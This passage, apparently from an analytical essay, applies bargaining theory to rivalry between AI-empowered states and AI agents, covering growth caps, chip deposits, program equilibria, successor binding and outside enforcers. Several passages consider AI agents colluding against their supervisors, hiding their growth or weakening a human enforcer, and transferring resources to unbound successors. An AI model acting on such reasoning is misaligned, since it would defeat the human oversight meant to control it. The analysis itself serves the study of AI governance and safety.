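| Lasting trade | The value of peace | 0.03 per period for each side |
| A binding promise by A | B's later share of the prize | From 0.36 to 0.42 per period |

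These changes are fairly small. Most of the objections concern whether they would last once A had grown stronger.

### Slower growth

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and preventing them from improving other AI systems. With two agents, the limit has to apply to how much faster one improves than the other. In the running example, cutting Δ from 0.4 to 0.2 would keep B at peace.

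A speed limit may not be enough if growth continues, as Krainin's work on slow shifts suggests. Suppose A gains 20 percentage points in every period. If it stops at 80 per cent, after two periods, peace is worth at most 4.82 to B, which is barely enough to keep B from attacking. If it goes on to 100 per cent, peace is worth at most 4.17, and B attacks at the start. The speed limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how far A's power can grow, or set so low that the end result is too distant for B to care much about.

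A also has to keep to the cap. If B can see a breach early enough to attack before A benefits, A has good reason to comply, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of a visible weapons programme. A cap on hardware would be easier to check than a cap on ability, though A could still grow stronger by using the same hardware better.

### Restraint that a rival can observe

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One approach is to make a promise more believable by making sacrifices to support it. Another is to make aggression very difficult or impossible, even for a future government that wanted it.

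A state gives poor evidence of restraint when it accepts a loss that doesn't depend on what it does later. An aggressive state would accept the same loss, because it gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better, but it has to exceed what the state would gain by breaking it. Damage to its reputation probably won't be enough, since a state with overwhelming power might stop caring what others think of it.

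A deposit that a side would lose if it attacked is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An AI agent could do the same with a hosting company that both sides trusted.

As an agent grows much richer, a deposit that once looked large may become trivial to it, so *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests adding to the deposit over time. A might also take the deposit back by force. If A recovered it whenever it won a fight, then in the running example A would expect to lose only a fifth of the deposit, which would have to rise from 0.62 to 3.1. If A were certain to win, no deposit would be large enough. The host could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so A would have to strike two targets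 at once.

The more speculative measures build restraint into machines. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy a state's own assets if that state struck first. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint about a serious breach would similarly bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a shield's owner might trick it into detecting an attack, and a false alarm might destroy valuable assets. The owner could also build new weapons without these limits. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a certain area, would be harder to fool.

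Other measures could start sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. A stronger government could probably undo either one. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that each measure is weak but suggests that several together might be enough.

This hope is reasonable when the rival is unsure what to expect. Suppose B thinks A might keep giving it half the prize after growing stronger, instead of the usual 0.36. If r is the chance that A does so, peace is worth 4.24 + 1.26r to B, and B stays at peace if r is above about 44 per cent. But B has to judge what A will want later. A government may change its aims once it could dominate others, and an AI agent's aims might change with its next update.

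### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a country can prevent attacks on its AI programme: protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rivals.

Hiding facilities, strengthening them and keeping backups can stop a preventive attack only if these protections help A more while it is weak than they do later. If they raised A's present chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent and left its later chance at 80, B would stay at peace. But good defences usually last, and if they raised A's chance by ten points in both periods, to 50 and then 90 per cent, B would still attack. Mueller adds that defenders pay most of the cost in advance, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains.

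A threat may take fewer resources, but A must still want to carry it out after an attack, and it must know whom to punish. If A announces exactly which actions would lead to retaliation, its threat becomes more believable and the rival learns how far it can safely go. A weaker agent would need a secure way to retaliate to make its threats credible.

A could reassure B by sharing technology that helps it keep up. Sharing enough to hold A's later chance of winning to 72 per cent would restore peace, and A couldn't easily take back what B had learned. But if the technology also strengthened B at once, cutting A's present chance from 40 to 32 per cent, B would attack anyway. Mueller notes that shared technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. A should therefore strengthen its own defences early and share technology that helps B mainly in later periods.

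Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Trade fits this description. He also points out that a country can't both make itself as safe as possible and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. Better ways of tracing attacks avoid this conflict, because they make the threat of retaliation more credible without making anyone else less secure.

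### Stockpiles and alternative suppliers

A party that fears a cut-off can store what it needs or find another seller. In the fuel example, a cut-off would raise A's chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent. If B stored enough fuel to keep A's chance at 60 per cent, the prospect of a cut-off would no longer give B a reason to attack. An agent that rents its model could keep an open-weight model on its own hardware, although that model would gradually fall behind.

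A stockpile eventually runs out, so it may only delay an attack. A second supplier offers longer protection if the rival can't block that supplier's deliveries too. Mueller thinks measures like backups pose little threat to others but may make a country or company less efficient. But a supplier may see a large stockpile as preparation for war. Japan, for example, stockpiled American materials while it prepared to expand.

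Becoming less dependent on each other can also remove a reason for peace. With the larger power shift and lasting trade worth 0.05 per period to each side, peace was worth up to 5.19 to B, so B didn't attack. Suppose each side finds other partners who would provide 0.04 of those gains even during a war. Each side would then lose only 0.01 per period in trade by fighting. Not counting the 0.04 that B gets either way, peace is worth at most 4.43 to B, so B attacks.

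B should have a secure source of whatever it needs to defend itself, but it can safely depend on A for goods that only make it richer. Computing power is hard to classify because an agent could use the same chips to serve customers and to defend its servers.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs might be able to show each other exactly how they will decide, which people can't do. Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma choose once between trading honestly and seizing the other's goods. If both trade, each gets 3. If only one seizes, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both seize, each gets 1. Each agent gets more by seizing, whatever the other does, so two rational agents end up with 1 each.

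Now suppose each agent submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. Both submit a program that trades if the other program is an exact copy of it and seizes otherwise. The two copies trade, so each agent gets 3. If one agent submitted anything else, the other's program would seize and the first agent would get at most 1, so neither has reason to change its program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work going back to 1984.

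Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, because one extra space in the code would lead both programs to seize. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. This program resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a third kind of program, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs cooperate if they can search through sufficiently long proofs, and neither can be tricked into cooperating alone.

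In the running example, A could give B a program that would still offer B at least 0.42 of the prize after A had grown stronger. A's later temptation to offer less would no longer limit what it could promise today. But the game assumes that the program A submits is the one that runs and that A can't replace it afterwards, and guaranteeing those two conditions is much of what makes the commitment problem hard.

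Reading code has also proved hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of such programs, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better, since models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it.

Partial information can also help. Duclaux and colleagues let programs learn a limited amount about their opponents and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible. They treat this as a danger because agents that can read each other might cooperate against the people who supervise them.

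### Proving which code is running

An agent could show its rival one program and run another. Even if the program is genuine, a modern AI system depends on a large neural network that nobody can read like ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' programs approximately, but this doesn't prove what those programs will do.

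A rival would also need to know that there were no other systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking much of a country's computing hardware. Special chips could enforce some limits on what runs on them, but the technology may take several years to develop. Inspection could also make an attack easier if B found flaws in A's code.

B doesn't need to be certain, however. Suppose A's program promises B half the prize, and B expects 0.36 if the program is false. Then 44 per cent confidence that the program is genuine is again enough. B would need less confidence if the promise were more generous, but might question A's reasons for making it.

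### Binding a successor

An agent's promise gives little assurance if its developer can soon replace the agent. A could also leave its own program unchanged but transfer its money and hardware to a new agent that has made no promises.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers an AI system that would help build a successor only if the successor had the same restrictions and would pass them on. Developers can't yet control a single system's behaviour reliably, and controlling a long series would be harder. Even if they succeeded, people might be unable to correct a mistake in the original restrictions.

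The promise might be easier to keep if it applied to the resources instead of the agent. If the chips ran only programs that included the agreed terms, those terms would bind whoever used the chips. A could still buy other chips, but that would take time and B might notice. The two agents could also train a successor together and give it control of the disputed resource, although each would have to check that the other hadn't tampered with the successor.

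### Commitments that clash

Reliable commitments can cause a fight if the agents commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) extends program games to study this problem, dropping the assumption that both sides choose their programs at the same time. Each side can make partial commitments early, learn more, and improve its ability to make commitments before choosing its final program. Once each side knows the other's program, they either agree on compatible demands or fall back on what they would do without a deal, which may mean fighting.

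DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. These assumptions remove both of Fearon's main explanations for war, yet the agents may still fight because they may guess wrongly about each other's commitments before those become known, and nothing in the model guarantees that they reach an equilibrium.

In the single-prize example, A can expect 0.32 from a fight and B 0.48. If A commits to accepting no less than 0.50 and B to no less than 0.60, their demands add up to 1.10, so they fight, although each would have done better by accepting the other's demand. A's demand may still have been sensible. If A could have settled for 0.40, it gets more on average by demanding 0.50 as long as the chance that B has already committed to 0.60 is below about 56 per cent. B can reason in much the same way.

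An agent might refuse to look at its rival's commitments so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because both agents may do it. It may be better for each to add a condition to its commitment for renegotiating if their demands clash. For example, the agents could divide the prize 40 to 60, in line with their chances of winning, and avoid the damage from fighting. They would have to agree on this fallback, and each would prefer one that favoured itself. But they would have good reason to accept an imperfect fallback if it left them better off than a fight would.

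### Law and other outside enforcement

Courts already solve many of these problems for people and companies. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, since each side agrees to honour it if the other does. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people and have more to lose from war. He also suggests including them in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other. Someone would also have to enforce these rights.

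Researchers have begun to test similar arrangements with language models. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents whose own interests conflict with the common interest can propose contracts or a mediator and vote on which to use. The benchmark also tests repeated play and reputation. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a study of these four mechanisms found that models with stronger reasoning were more likely to defect in one-shot games. Greater ability therefore doesn't remove the need for enforcement. But contracts in these games are binding by design, so the results can't show what happens when a player is strong enough to break one.

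Suppose A and B have strengths of 2 and 3 and agree to take half the prize each, which is worth 5 in total to each of them. An enforcer with a strength of 20 will confront whichever side attacks, and if the enforcer wins, it takes everything the attacker has gained. As before, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength.

| A's strength | Value to A of fighting B | Enforcer's chance of beating A | Value to A after enforcement |
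| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6.4 | 63% | 2.4 |
| 48 | 7.5 | 29% | 5.3 |

At a strength of 12, A could beat B 80 per cent of the time but does better by keeping the agreement. At 48, A does better by breaking it. B may be worse off than without an enforcer, because the enforcer would have stopped B from attacking while A was still weak.

As A grows, the enforcer also loses power relative to A and may have reason to act against A while it still can. If A expects this, it may try to hide its growth or weaken the enforcer first. A human government could face this problem with an AI agent even if the agent had never broken a contract.

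The enforcer could try to keep pace by using equally capable AI systems of its own, but it would need to be sure those systems would obey it. It could also control something A needs, such as electricity or access to customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for separating military from civilian AI. Companies would have reason to comply because they could otherwise lose valuable markets. That threat would stop deterring A once it no longer needed those markets, so the enforcer would have to impose growth limits or collect deposits before then.
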